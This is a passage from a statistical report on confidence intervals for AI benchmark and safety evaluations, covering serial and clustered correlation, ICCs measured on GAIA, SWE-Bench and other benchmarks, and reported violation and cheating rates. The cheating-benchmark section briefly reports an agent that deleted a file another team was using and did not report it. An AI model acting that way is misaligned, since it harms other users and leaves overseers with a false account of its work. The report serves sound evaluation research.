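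Self-normalisation probably has a larger advantage when correlation lasts longer. Gnettner and Kirch's sequence, as Kutta and Shao ran it, uses blocks of √n observations. At observation 500, its variance estimate is on average about 9% too low if the correlation between neighbours is 0.6, and about 40% too low if it is 0.9. The three-block normaliser uses windows of 125 observations in this experiment, and its shortfalls are about 2% and 8%. Kutta and Shao didn't simulate correlations above 0.6, where their method probably has its largest advantage.

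### Upper quantiles as a guide to rare events

All of these series take continuous values, but we can also learn something about scores of 0 and 1 from the results for quantiles. An observation exceeds the 95th percentile 5% of the time. In large samples, the error in estimating that percentile depends on how many observations exceed its true value, and this count behaves like a count of violations at a rate of 5%. If neighbouring observations have a correlation of 0.6, neighbouring exceedances have a correlation of about 0.27.

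Coverage was clearly lower for this percentile than for the mean, especially after a short burn-in. These are the results for normal data with a correlation of 0.6:

| Burn-in | Expected exceedances in the burn-in | Three-block coverage | Forward coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.5 | 92.1% | 88.45% |
| 500 | 25 | 93.3% | 91.15% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 93.9% | 92.15% |

Observations exceed the median 50% of the time. With a burn-in of 250, intervals for the median had coverage of 94.0% with the three-block method and 93.05% with the forward one. This suggests that much of the shortfall occurs because exceedances are rare. If the same pattern holds for violations, an agent with a violation rate of 1% would need a burn-in of about 5,000 episodes to match the last row of the table. The comparison is indirect, though, because the interval is for the percentile itself, not for the rate at which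 observations exceed it.

Kutta and Shao also ran Howard and Ramdas's confidence sequence for quantiles, which assumes independent data. At a correlation of 0.6, its coverage throughout the run fell from 96.2% to 46.35% for the median, and from 96.3% to 71.3% for the 95th percentile. The smaller fall for the 95th percentile makes sense because the correlation between neighbouring 0/1 outcomes is about 0.27 for that quantile and 0.41 for the median. Two quantities computed from the same run can therefore need quite different corrections.

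### Short series

Shao studied much shorter series, of 50 observations, with correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.8 between neighbours and 2,000 repetitions. All the methods had coverage below 95% for the mean. At a correlation of 0.8, 50 observations give only about as much information about the mean as six independent ones, so this is a severe test. As the correlation rose, coverage fell quickly for the normal approximation and for a block bootstrap that doesn't rescale by a variance estimate. The self-normalised intervals were wider than those from either of these methods.

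For the median of a series with a correlation of 0.7, the coverage of Shao's interval improved from 92.4% with 150 observations to 94.2% with 600, based on 10,000 repetitions. Five other processes, some with heavy-tailed noise, gave similar figures.

Self-normalisation improved coverage over a conventional variance estimate much more for some quantities than for others. For the covariance between neighbouring observations in the same series, the self-normalised interval had 88.4% coverage with 150 observations, compared with 75.7% for the conventional one. When the variance of the noise changed over time, coverage was 78.3% and 68.4% respectively. For the correlation between neighbours, which is the covariance divided by the variance, the two methods had 95.6% and 93.8% coverage in the original series. Self-normalisation therefore removed only part of the coverage error for the covariance,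 where the error was largest.

### Overlapping batches at a correlation of 0.9

In *Overlapping Batch Confidence Intervals on Statistical Functionals Constructed from Time Series*, Su, Pasupathy and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours. They built a confidence interval for that correlation, not for the mean of the series. They estimated the correlation from the whole run and from every window of a given length, then set the interval's width from the differences between these estimates.

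| Window length | Coverage | Width relative to the shortest windows |
|---|---|---|
| About 31 observations | 90.0% | 1.00 |
| 100 observations | 92.9% | 1.18 |
| 250 observations | 93.4% | 1.34 |

(The published half-widths are 0.272, 0.320 and 0.365. They seem to be ten times too large, since the estimate's standard error is only about 0.014, but their ratios are still informative.)

Longer windows brought coverage closer to 95% but widened the interval. The multiplier has to match the window length. Su and colleagues point out that the usual normal or Student's t multipliers can be more than 10% too small when long windows overlap.

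A version centred on the average of the window estimates did much worse, with coverage of 54.6% for windows of 100 observations and 85.9% for windows of 250. Estimates of a strong correlation from short series are biased downwards, and averaging many of them doesn't remove the bias. A violation rate in a settled run wouldn't have this problem, because the average score in a window is unbiased whatever the window's length.

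Reducing the overlap between windows raised coverage a little further. In 10,000 repetitions, four separate blocks of 250 observations gave 94.7% coverage, compared with 93.0% for fully overlapping windows of the same length. The interval from the separate blocks was 27% wider.

For the mean of such a series, ordinary batch means underestimates the variance by 10% with ten blocks and 28% with 30. If the block averages are otherwise close to independent and normal, we can estimate from this that coverage is about 94% with ten blocks and 91% with 30. As in the experiment, estimated coverage is higher with longer blocks.

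### Clustered questions

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova ran experiments with scores of 0 and 1. The CLT is the central limit theorem, the basis of the naive interval. The paper concerns small benchmarks, such as mathematics competitions with 15 problems or a set of 75 machine-learning tasks.

Each experiment used 100 randomly drawn true accuracies and 200 simulated datasets for each accuracy at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 datasets. Repeating each experiment with five random seeds gave standard errors in coverage of about 0.1 percentage points or less.

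In the simplest experiment, the questions were independent and every true accuracy between 0 and 1 was equally likely. With 100 questions, the naive interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. A direct calculation for the same set-up gives coverage of about 77% with ten questions and 50% with three. With three questions, half of all datasets have either all answers right or all answers wrong, and the interval then has zero width. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval had close to the intended coverage at every dataset size.

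The clustered experiment generates data in four steps:

1. Draw the model's overall accuracy θ uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Draw a number d from an exponential distribution with mean 1. It controls how similar the clusters are.
3. For each cluster, such as a set of questions about one passage, draw an accuracy from a beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ). This distribution has mean θ, and is more spread out when d is small.
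4. Score each question in the cluster as 1 with that probability and as 0 otherwise.

The Bayesian interval uses the same model to estimate θ from the data. The method draws 10,000 random pairs of θ and d, and weights each pair by the probability of the observed number of correct answers in every cluster, given that pair. It then resamples the values of θ according to these weights and takes the middle 95%. The model is called hierarchical because it has one level for the clusters and another for the questions.

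This was the only method with the right coverage across all four sizes. Miller's clustered standard error, the naive interval, the bootstrap, and the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals all gave too little coverage in small samples. Wilson and Clopper–Pearson failed because Bowyer and colleagues applied them as if the questions were independent.

The clustering in this experiment is very strong. For a given d, the intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + d), so it averages about 0.6 and is below 0.2 in only 2% of datasets. With a correlation of 0.6, 100 questions in clusters of five give about as much information as 29 independent questions. Intervals that ignore clustering would do less badly on data with weaker correlation.

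The Bayesian interval also had an advantage it wouldn't have on real data, because the simulation drew the parameters from its prior and the data from its model. Under those conditions, the rules of probability imply that a 95% Bayesian interval contains the true value in exactly 95% of cases on average, at any sample size. The experiment therefore confirms that the computation works and shows how far the other methods fall short, but it provides little evidence about how the Bayesian interval performs when the prior or model is wrong.

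Bowyer and colleagues partly tested robustness by drawing θ from distributions that favoured middling, high or low accuracies, and by fixing it at 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. The analysis still assumed a uniform distribution, and coverage of the hierarchical interval remained close to ideal. But all these tests kept the beta distribution of cluster accuracies and the same distribution of d, and none included clusters that differ in some other way or depend on one another.

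The prior for d matters most when the data contain little information about d. Suppose an agent completes 40 episodes in each of 25 environments without a violation. The Bayesian hierarchical model then gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of roughly 6.5% for the violation rate. The bound from an effective sample size is 2.6% if the intraclass correlation is 0.2, and 11.3% without any assumption about correlation within environments. The hierarchical model's bound lies between these two because its prior gives strong clustering a high probability, and a count of zero violations can't correct that.

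### The dispute over the central limit theorem

Miller's guide builds its intervals on the central limit theorem and presents the clustered standard error as a natural extension. Bowyer and colleagues accept that this works for benchmarks with thousands of questions but object to using it for those with tens or a few hundred. For these smaller benchmarks, they recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals when questions are independent and the hierarchical model when questions are clustered. They give no exact threshold because the size at which the normal approximation becomes adequate depends on the data.

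They also argue that evaluators can use the alternative intervals for benchmarks of any size, without finding that threshold, because these intervals take at most 200 milliseconds to compute in their tests and do no worse on large benchmarks. This argument is strong for independent questions, where the Wilson interval requires no prior and standard software includes it.

It is weaker for clustered questions. Graubard and Korn published a non-Bayesian method for clustered survey data in 1998, and Saha and colleagues put the intraclass correlation directly into Wilson's formula in 2015, although Bowyer and colleagues write that they know of no readily available non-Bayesian method for such data. The experiment also tested Miller's formula in its basic form, with the normal multiplier and no correction for a small number of clusters. Student's t or a jackknife might therefore remove some of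 its undercoverage, but the comparison included neither.

For agent evaluations, the number of environments matters more to this dispute than the number of episodes. If an evaluation has 1,000 episodes in ten environments, its clustered interval is based on only ten independent averages, so the warning about small samples applies. Miller's examples are much safer because they have at least 250 clusters. The two positions conflict little, since the full title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper limits its advice to evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points.

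### Correlated violations at rates below 5%

Safety evaluations often combine strong correlation with a violation rate of 1% or less, but none of these experiments gives a coverage figure for that combination. The experiments by Kutta and Shao, by Shao, and by Su and colleagues used no series of 0/1 scores. Bowyer and colleagues tested an accuracy of 0.95, which is equivalent to a violation rate of 5%, but they used at most 100 questions, so a dataset contains at most five violations on average. Their uniform draws include lower rates, but they averaged the results over all draws.

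In a simple case, coverage can be calculated exactly rather than simulated. Suppose some environments have a flaw that causes violations in exactly 10 of their 40 episodes, and the others never produce any. The evaluator samples environments at random and applies the t interval to their violation rates.

| True violation rate | Share of environments with the flaw | Coverage with 25 environments |
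|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 90% |
| 2% | 8% | 87% |
| 1% | 4% | 64% |

At a true rate of 1%, a sample of 25 environments has a 36% chance of containing none with the flaw. The interval is then 0% to 0%, and these samples account for nearly all the intervals that miss the true rate. With 100 environments, coverage rises to 91%, and most of the remaining misses come from samples with no flawed environment or only one. The t multiplier makes little difference because the problem is too few flawed environments in the sample.

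### What simulations leave open

One realistic simulated process with poor coverage is enough to show that a method can fail. Showing that a method works for a particular evaluation is harder, because the result applies only to the processes the researcher chose to simulate. In Kutta and Shao's series, the correlation shrinks by a constant factor at each step and the true mean never changes. In Bowyer and colleagues' data, the clusters are independent given θ and d. An agent whose memory fades slowly, or a grader prompt that shifts every score, violates these assumptions.

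Coverage also depends on which rate the interval is meant to contain. If a simulation includes a random shift in the rate from the choice of grader prompt, the same interval may have 95% coverage for the rate under that prompt and 50% coverage for the average rate over many prompts.

Averages can hide poor coverage too. For 100 independent questions and a uniform prior, the two-sided 95% Bayesian interval starts at 0.025% if there are no violations, and higher if there are any. The interval would never contain a true violation rate of 0.01%, even though coverage averages 95% over all possible rates. A one-sided upper bound avoids this failure, and a safety claim usually needs only the upper bound.

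An evaluator can make simulations more relevant by copying the design of the actual evaluation. For an evaluation with 25 environments and 40 episodes in each, the evaluator would simulate data with that layout, varying the violation rate, the strength of correlation, and whether differences between environments are smooth or all-or-none. The lowest coverage among the plausible cases is more informative than the average. Deciding which cases are plausible requires measurements from real evaluations.

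## Measured correlation in real benchmark data

Researchers have measured correlation between trials that share a source text, a task, a conversation or a software environment. Some publish an ICC, but where they publish only standard errors or scores, the ICCs given here are rough conversions from those figures. Nearly all the data are accuracies on ordinary benchmarks, not violation rates.

### Questions from the same source

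In 2024, Miller compared clustered and naive standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has 250 school math problems, each in ten languages. The design effect is the squared ratio of the clustered standard error to the naive one. Combined with the average cluster size, it gives a rough ICC.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ naive standard error | Design effect | Rough ICC | Coverage of the naive interval |
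|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 0.54 | 48% |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 0.28 | 70% |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 0.09 | 93% |

(The coverage figures assume normally distributed errors and a target of new passages or problems.)

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H, but they are equivalent to only about 1,030 independent questions, compared with 2,900 for RACE-H. Miller concluded that the confidence intervals for reading-comprehension benchmarks in Meta's Llama 3 technical report were probably too narrow.

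The conversion is exact only for clusters of equal size. When sizes vary, large clusters contribute far more pairs of correlated questions than small ones, so the formula should use the expected size of the cluster containing a randomly chosen question, which is larger than the average cluster size. If the standard deviation of DROP's cluster sizes were half their mean, this size would be 20.5 questions instead of 16.4, and the ICC would be 0.43 instead of 0.54. MGSM's clusters are all the same size because every problem appears in exactly ten languages.

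DROP and RACE-H are both reading-comprehension benchmarks, but their ICCs differ by a factor of about six, so an evaluator can't assume that similar benchmarks have similar ICCs. Questions generated from the same template can be even more strongly correlated. Qiu's results for ten GSM-Symbolic templates imply an ICC of roughly 0.7.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* gives ICCs for GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning, calculation or the use of tools. GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, attempted each of its 165 validation questions 64 times in 2025. The last two columns of this table are converted from the published variances.

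| GAIA level | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Chance that two attempts at a question disagree | Effective number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (53 questions) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 16% | 93 of 3,392 |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 11% | 68 of 3,392 |
| 2 (86 questions) | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.66 | 12% | 129 of 5,504 |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 13% | 115 of 5,504 |
| 3 (26 questions) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 9% | 83 of 1,664 |
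| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 19% | 41 of 1,664 |

In a separate comparison of seven models on 50 GAIA questions, the ICC stayed between 0.67 and 0.77, although accuracy ranged from 13% to 59%. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires finding and combining facts from several documents, the ICC ranged from 0.50 to 0.74.

An agent's ICC depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty for that agent, as well as on its consistency, but the paper treats a high ICC as a sign of consistency. On Level 3, GPT-5 has twice the ICC of GPT-4o, which the paper attributes partly to greater consistency. Yet two GPT-5 attempts at the same question disagree about twice as often as two GPT-4o attempts. GPT-4o has a low ICC mainly because it fails almost every question, which leaves little difference between the questions.

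On FRAMES, GPT-5 has a lower ICC than GPT-4o with search (0.50 versus 0.74), both because its attempts at the same question disagree more often (18% versus 13%) and because its accuracy varies less between questions. Since the ICC depends on both factors, the rate of disagreement is also needed to judge how consistent an agent is.

The reason the ICC is high doesn't matter for a confidence interval. Pooling GPT-4o's 3,392 attempts at Level 1 as if they were independent gives ±1.4 percentage points. The paper recommends this formula among others, but the interval in its results is ±8.7 points, which we get by treating each question's average as one observation. That interval suits a claim about new questions. For the average over these 53 questions alone, the half-width is about 0.9 points. The pooled interval is therefore too narrow for new questions and too wide for these 53, and a higher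 ICC makes both errors larger.

The number of attempts also affects the ICC estimate. For GPT-4o on Level 3, the estimate was 0.43 with two attempts per question and 0.30 with 64. The paper attributes the fall to regression to the mean, but the formula alone would produce a fall at least this large, because it uses the variance of the observed question averages without subtracting the noise in them. That noise is substantial when each average comes from two attempts. An evaluator with only a few attempts per task should subtract it before using the ICC to plan an evaluation.

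Coding tasks give similar figures. The two width ratios that Zhou and colleagues found for pooled intervals imply ICCs of about 0.80 and 0.74.

Some correlation remains after allowing for each task's general difficulty. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek started from a Rasch model, in which each agent has one ability, each task has one difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them. They then let success rates vary around the model's predictions with a beta-binomial distribution. This fitted the data markedly better on both AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools.

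The extra variation could arise if, for example, one agent is unusually good with a particular tool. It hardly affected the agents' ranking, but Buran and Čadek found that standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty. An interval for the difference between two agents should therefore allow for different tasks being hard for different agents, as Miller's paired formula does.

### Repeated judgements of the same answer

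Evaluators sometimes ask a model to grade the same answer several times and average the verdicts. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* measures how much this helps. Seven open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, judged whether answers to reasoning questions were correct. Each judged every answer ten times under each of three prompts.

On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the ICC ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements were worth only between one and two independent ones. This correlation means that a grader tends to repeat the same mistake on the same answer. It doesn't simply reflect graders accepting correct answers more often, because the calculation treats correct and incorrect answers separately.

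The strength of the correlation was not clearly related to model size. Graders' ratings of item difficulty explained at most 35% of the extra variation, and usually much less.

Ignoring this correlation can also bias the estimates. A common type of statistical model infers a grader's error rates from how often its judgements disagree, without human labels. If the model assumes that the judgements are independent, it counts repeated errors as agreement on the right answer. In all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, the resulting 95% interval for the share of wrong answers the grader accepts did not contain the value from human labels.

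Adding one correlation parameter raised this coverage to 90% on the balanced data, but only to 57% on a harder set. Most of the remaining failures occurred where the grader accepted wrong answers at least as often as correct ones. In those cases, the evaluator can't tell from unlabelled judgements which verdicts are right, and needs some human labels.

### Messages in the same conversation

The OpenAssistant dataset contains human ratings of messages written by people. Its conversations form trees because one message can have several replies. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* treats each of 9,808 trees as a cluster and estimates the average ratings for quality, creativity, humour and toxicity across 81,937 messages.

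The researchers deleted some ratings at random, with probabilities that depended on the earlier conversation, then used a statistical adjustment to correct for the missing ones. Intervals that allowed for correlation within trees were at least 10% wider than intervals that assumed independence, which corresponds to a design effect of at least 1.21. If the trees were equal in size, with about eight messages each, the ICC would be at least 0.03.

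These figures are minimums for the adjusted estimates, so the correlation between the raw ratings could be different. In another analysis of the same data, the chance of a missing rating depended only on the message and the language. There, the humour interval that assumed independence missed the full-data average, but the one that allowed for clusters contained it. This is weak evidence about coverage because it is a single miss.

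### Attempts in the same run

Repeating a whole benchmark can reveal influences that affect every attempt in a run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) did this with SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported software problem. The paper tested three models with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and passes results back to it) and two temperatures, which control how randomly a model chooses its words. It ran each of these 12 set-ups ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

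The standard deviation of the score between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the set-up, and the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may therefore be noise. They calculate that with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% power takes about nine runs of each agent.

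Runs differed even at temperature zero, where the model is supposed to always choose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). The standard deviations were between 1.0 and 1.8 points. Small numerical differences in the computing system can change one token, which then affects the agent's later steps. In one example, two runs had the same first 93 tokens and then diverged, and only one of them solved the task.

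The naive formula gives a standard error of 1.7 to 2.2 points for a single run. In all 12 set-ups, this is larger than the measured standard deviation, because every run used the same 500 tasks.

We can use this to check whether attempts in the same run share some other influence, such as an overloaded server. DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per run. In sets of five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% every time. If success rates across tasks roughly follow a beta distribution, these figures imply an ICC of about 0.6 between attempts at the same task. If attempts in the same run had nothing else in common, the score would then have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points between runs. The measured value was 1.5. For Devstral-2 with the nano-agent scaffold, the same calculation gives an ICC of about 0.7 and a predicted standard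 deviation of 1.2 points, and the measured value was 1.1.

These two set-ups show no sign of a shared influence within runs. But ten runs determine a standard deviation only to within about 24%, so a shared shift of one point could easily go undetected.

Factors that stay the same in every run, such as the scaffold, can affect accuracy much more than the factors that vary between runs. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks with nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym, a difference of nearly 29 points. For a claim about accuracy across reasonable scaffolds, the choice of scaffold adds more uncertainty than all the variation between runs.

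Averaging ten runs helps less when the claim is about new tasks rather than these 500. For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, it reduces the standard error to about 0.5 points for the 500 tasks. For new tasks of the same kind, the standard error would still be about 1.7 points, and higher if tasks from the same software project are correlated. The nine runs in the power calculation are therefore enough only for a claim about these 500 tasks.

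### Attempts with the same configuration

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) varied five parts of an agent's configuration, including the information it received, its time limit and the model it used. The agent had to find and operate specialist scientific models, for example to predict RNA structure. For each of four tasks, the study ran 432 configurations five times each.

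Across the four tasks, 42% of configurations finished in some runs but not in others. On three of the tasks, Wiedmann and colleagues also measured how much the agent closed the gap between the language model working alone and the specialist model. Differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variance in this score among runs that made a genuine attempt, and 39.4% among all runs that finished.

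This share is also an ICC, but the clusters are configurations, so it isn't comparable with the GAIA figures, where the clusters are questions. If the correlation is a constant 0.46, about 81% of the variance in a five-run average reflects real differences between configurations. That fits Wiedmann and colleagues' conclusion that about five runs are enough, on average, to tell configurations apart, although the interval for any single configuration remains wide.

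### Attempts in the same app

Evaluation results for agents that operate phone apps can be correlated at several levels. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) introduces DigiWorld, a benchmark of 15 simulated apps with 387 scenarios, such as sending money to a contact. Each scenario can run with different data, visual themes and starting screens, and the agent can attempt each version several times.

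The success rates of scenarios within an app had a standard deviation of 0.39, which D'Oro and colleagues reduced to 0.25 to correct for sampling noise. With an average success rate of about 41%, these standard deviations imply ICCs of roughly 0.6 and 0.3 for attempts at different versions of the same scenario. The higher ICC seems more plausible because each scenario's rate came from about 57 attempts, and correcting for the noise from that many attempts would reduce the standard deviation only to about 0.38, or slightly less if attempts at the same version are strongly correlated.

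D'Oro and colleagues then simulated evaluations using the lower figure and compared bootstraps that resample different layers:

| Layers resampled | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Attempts only | 17% |
| Attempts and versions | 56% |
| Attempts, versions and scenarios | 95% |

Resampling only the attempts captures the agent's randomness but treats the scenarios as fixed, so it misses most of the variation in this simulation. However, in other simulations with much smaller differences between scenarios, the full method had 100% coverage, which suggests that its intervals were wider than necessary. This is consistent with the double counting that occurs when a hierarchical bootstrap resamples several layers.

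None of these bootstraps resamples the apps, because D'Oro and colleagues treat the 15 apps as a fixed set. The 95% coverage therefore applies to average performance on these apps, not on apps in general.

### Comparing interval methods on real data

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, an ICML 2026 paper, compares four methods on question-answering benchmarks and one agent benchmark: naive intervals, a bootstrap that resamples single items, a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters, and a hierarchical Bayesian model. It also tests how the methods perform on the agent benchmark when data are scarce.

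The two methods that ignore clusters gave biased estimates of performance, which could make differences between models look significant when they weren't. The cluster bootstrap accounts for clusters, but its estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. The Bayesian model was the most stable on the agent benchmark. Its estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

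Stability is useful, but it doesn't guarantee coverage. A hierarchical model with a prior pulls noisy estimates towards a common value, so they move less when data are removed, even if that value is wrong. A bootstrap normally keeps the estimate from the observed sample, so the estimate changes when the sample does.

Part of the bias may also arise because the two methods can estimate different quantities. A plain average gives larger clusters more weight, while a hierarchical model can estimate the average for a typical cluster.

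### Successive episodes

None of these studies measured serial correlation between successive agent episodes. Bjarnason and colleagues compared whole runs, and the GAIA analysis treats the 64 attempts at each question as interchangeable. DigiWorld resets the app before every attempt, so changes to the app's data cannot carry over to the next attempt. Wiedmann and colleagues varied parts of the agent but not its memory. The correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring episodes in the earlier examples is therefore an illustration, not a typical value.

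Measuring the correlation caused by carried-over state would require an agent that keeps its memory or files between episodes, and a record of the order in which episodes ran. Tasks should run in random order. Otherwise, neighbouring episodes may be correlated only because their tasks are similar. Repeating all the tasks with fresh agents in different orders would let the evaluator subtract each task's average score, which removes much of the noise from differences in difficulty.

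Comparing only neighbouring episodes could miss correlation that matters. In a run of 1,000 episodes, the standard error of an estimated correlation between neighbours is about 0.03 if the episodes are independent. A correlation that starts at 0.02 and fades steadily to zero over 200 episodes would be too weak to detect this way, but would give a design effect of nearly 5. An evaluator should also compare the averages of long blocks, which would reveal weak correlation that lasts for many episodes.

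Correlation is harder to measure when violations are rare. With a 4% violation rate and 1,000 independent episodes, we would expect a violation to directly follow another 1.6 times. A correlation of 0.1 between neighbours would raise this to 5.4. Counts this small vary so much by chance that a reliable measurement would need several long runs.

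## Published safety rates and the intervals reported with them

The strength of correlation in accuracy data is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave. EU-Agent-Bench is one of the few benchmarks that report a safety rate both with and without adjusting for clustering.

### EU-Agent-Bench: 60 requests behind 6,000 trials

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents break European Union law when users make ordinary requests. In one scenario, the agent works for a car insurer and has to summarise a dashcam video, including the relevant sounds. Voice detection is optional, and the benchmark counts it as a breach of data protection law. A trial scores 0 if any of the agent's tool calls contains an illegal setting and 1 otherwise, so the average score is the rate of legal behaviour.

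The benchmark started with 60 handwritten requests, ten in each of six areas of law. A language model then wrote nine variations of each, changing names, numbers and phrasing but keeping the substance. Seven models each attempted the 600 requests ten times, for up to 6,000 trials per model.

Following Miller's guide, Lichkovski and colleagues averaged the ten trials for each request. They calculated a standard interval by treating the 600 averages as independent, and a clustered interval by treating each original request and its variations as one cluster.

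| Model | Legal behavior | Standard 95% interval | Clustered 95% interval | Ratio of widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.3% | 46.1–64.5% | 46.1–64.5% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.7% | 49.5–55.9% | 44.5–60.8% | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 45.7–53.2% | 40.2–58.8% | 2.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 45.4% | 42.8–48.1% | 37.4–53.4% | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 45.1% | 42.1–48.2% | 36.2–54.1% | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 40.6% | 37.3–44.0% | 32.3–49.0% | 2.5 |
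| Qwen3 14B | 38.1% | 34.6–41.7% | 29.0–47.3% | 2.6 |

The two intervals for Gemini are identical, almost certainly because of a mistake in the table. For the standard interval to be that wide, the 600 averages would need a standard deviation of about 115 percentage points, but the standard deviation of numbers between 0% and 100% can't be much above 50 points.

For the other six models, the ratios correspond to design effects of about 6 to 9, where the maximum for equal clusters of ten is 10. The variations therefore added little information, and the 600 requests were equivalent to only about 65 to 100 independent ones.

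Some differences between models are less clear with the wider intervals. The three Qwen3 models appear clearly different from one another with the standard intervals, but their clustered intervals all overlap. Lichkovski and colleagues report a gap of 27.4 points between the best and worst models, although the rates in their table differ by 17.2. If the two results were independent, 17.2 points would be about 2.6 standard errors. That difference would be statistically significant for one comparison planned in advance, but not after a simple correction for the 21 possible pairs of models. A paired analysis would probably be more precise, because every model received the same requests.

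Lichkovski and colleagues also found that adding the relevant laws to Gemini's instructions made a negligible difference. This is weak evidence that adding them doesn't help, because an unpaired comparison with clustered intervals this wide could miss a true improvement of 10 points.

The right interval depends on the claim. For the average over these 600 requests, only the randomness of the trials matters, and the half-width would be at most 1.3 points with all 6,000 trials. For new requests of the same kind, the right half-width is the clustered one of 8 to 9 points, which the few-cluster correction would widen by only about 3%. The standard interval, with a half-width of about 3 points, suits neither claim. For a claim about EU law in general, even the clustered interval may be too narrow, because the ten requests in each area share the same instructions and tools and there are only six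 areas.

Excluding trials can also bias a published rate. Lichkovski and colleagues dropped every trial in which the agent didn't call the tool that the request required, which left only about 30% of trials in the worst-affected area. If an agent sometimes avoids a tool because using it seems illegal, the rate leaves out some of its most cautious behavior, and a wider interval can't correct for that.

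### Cheating rates from 25 scenarios

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat, covering 20 models. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has the highest, 62.8%.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

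The total number of runs is unclear. If each scenario had exactly five runs, every model's rate would be a multiple of 0.8%, but the published rates include 1.1% and 4.1%, so some scenarios presumably have several variants.

Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for the 4.1% cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, without a confidence level or method. If this is a 95% interval from resampling whole scenarios, the scenarios' cheating rates have a standard deviation of about 8 points, as they would, for example, if the model cheated in a fifth of runs in five scenarios and never in the other 20. But we can't infer the method from the width alone, because about 140 independent runs would give a similar width.

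Even without an interval, a reader can work out how wide a t interval could be. If G clusters have equal weight and an average rate of p, the estimated standard error can't exceed

√(p(1 − p)/(G − 1)).

It reaches this maximum when the agent cheats in every run of some clusters and in none of the others. With 25 scenarios, the half-width is at most 8 points for GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 4.1% and 20 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of 62.8%. Even the widest interval for Gemini 3.8 Flash stays above 40%, so its rate is clearly much higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's if the scenarios are independent. The difference between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, could be due to the choice of scenarios.

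Low rates are harder to generalise to new scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could come from a single scenario in which it cheats 20% of the time, and another 25 scenarios might include none like it, or three. If only one of 25 independent scenarios had any cheating, the 95% upper bound on the share of scenarios with cheating would be 17.6%.

An interval that reflects only variation between runs is enough to compare models on these 25 scenarios. Gray Swan describes the benchmark more broadly, as a measure of how often agents cheat "to complete ordinary tasks", and an interval for that broader rate should also account for the choice of scenarios. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios, so treating them as a random sample of ordinary tasks is an idealisation. If scenarios in the same environment share weaknesses, the number of independent units is closer to 11 than to 25.

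Uncertainty from the choice of tasks can be much larger than uncertainty from rerunning the same tasks. *PHYSDESIGNBENCH* (Momeni, Rahmani et al., 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 16 open-ended engineering design tasks and reported an average score of 31.6 out of 100, with a 95% interval of ±12.3 points from resampling tasks. That interval corresponds to a standard error of about 6.3 points for generalizing to new tasks. Across three runs of the same 16 tasks, the average score had a standard deviation of 2.0 points.

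### Cheating counts without task counts

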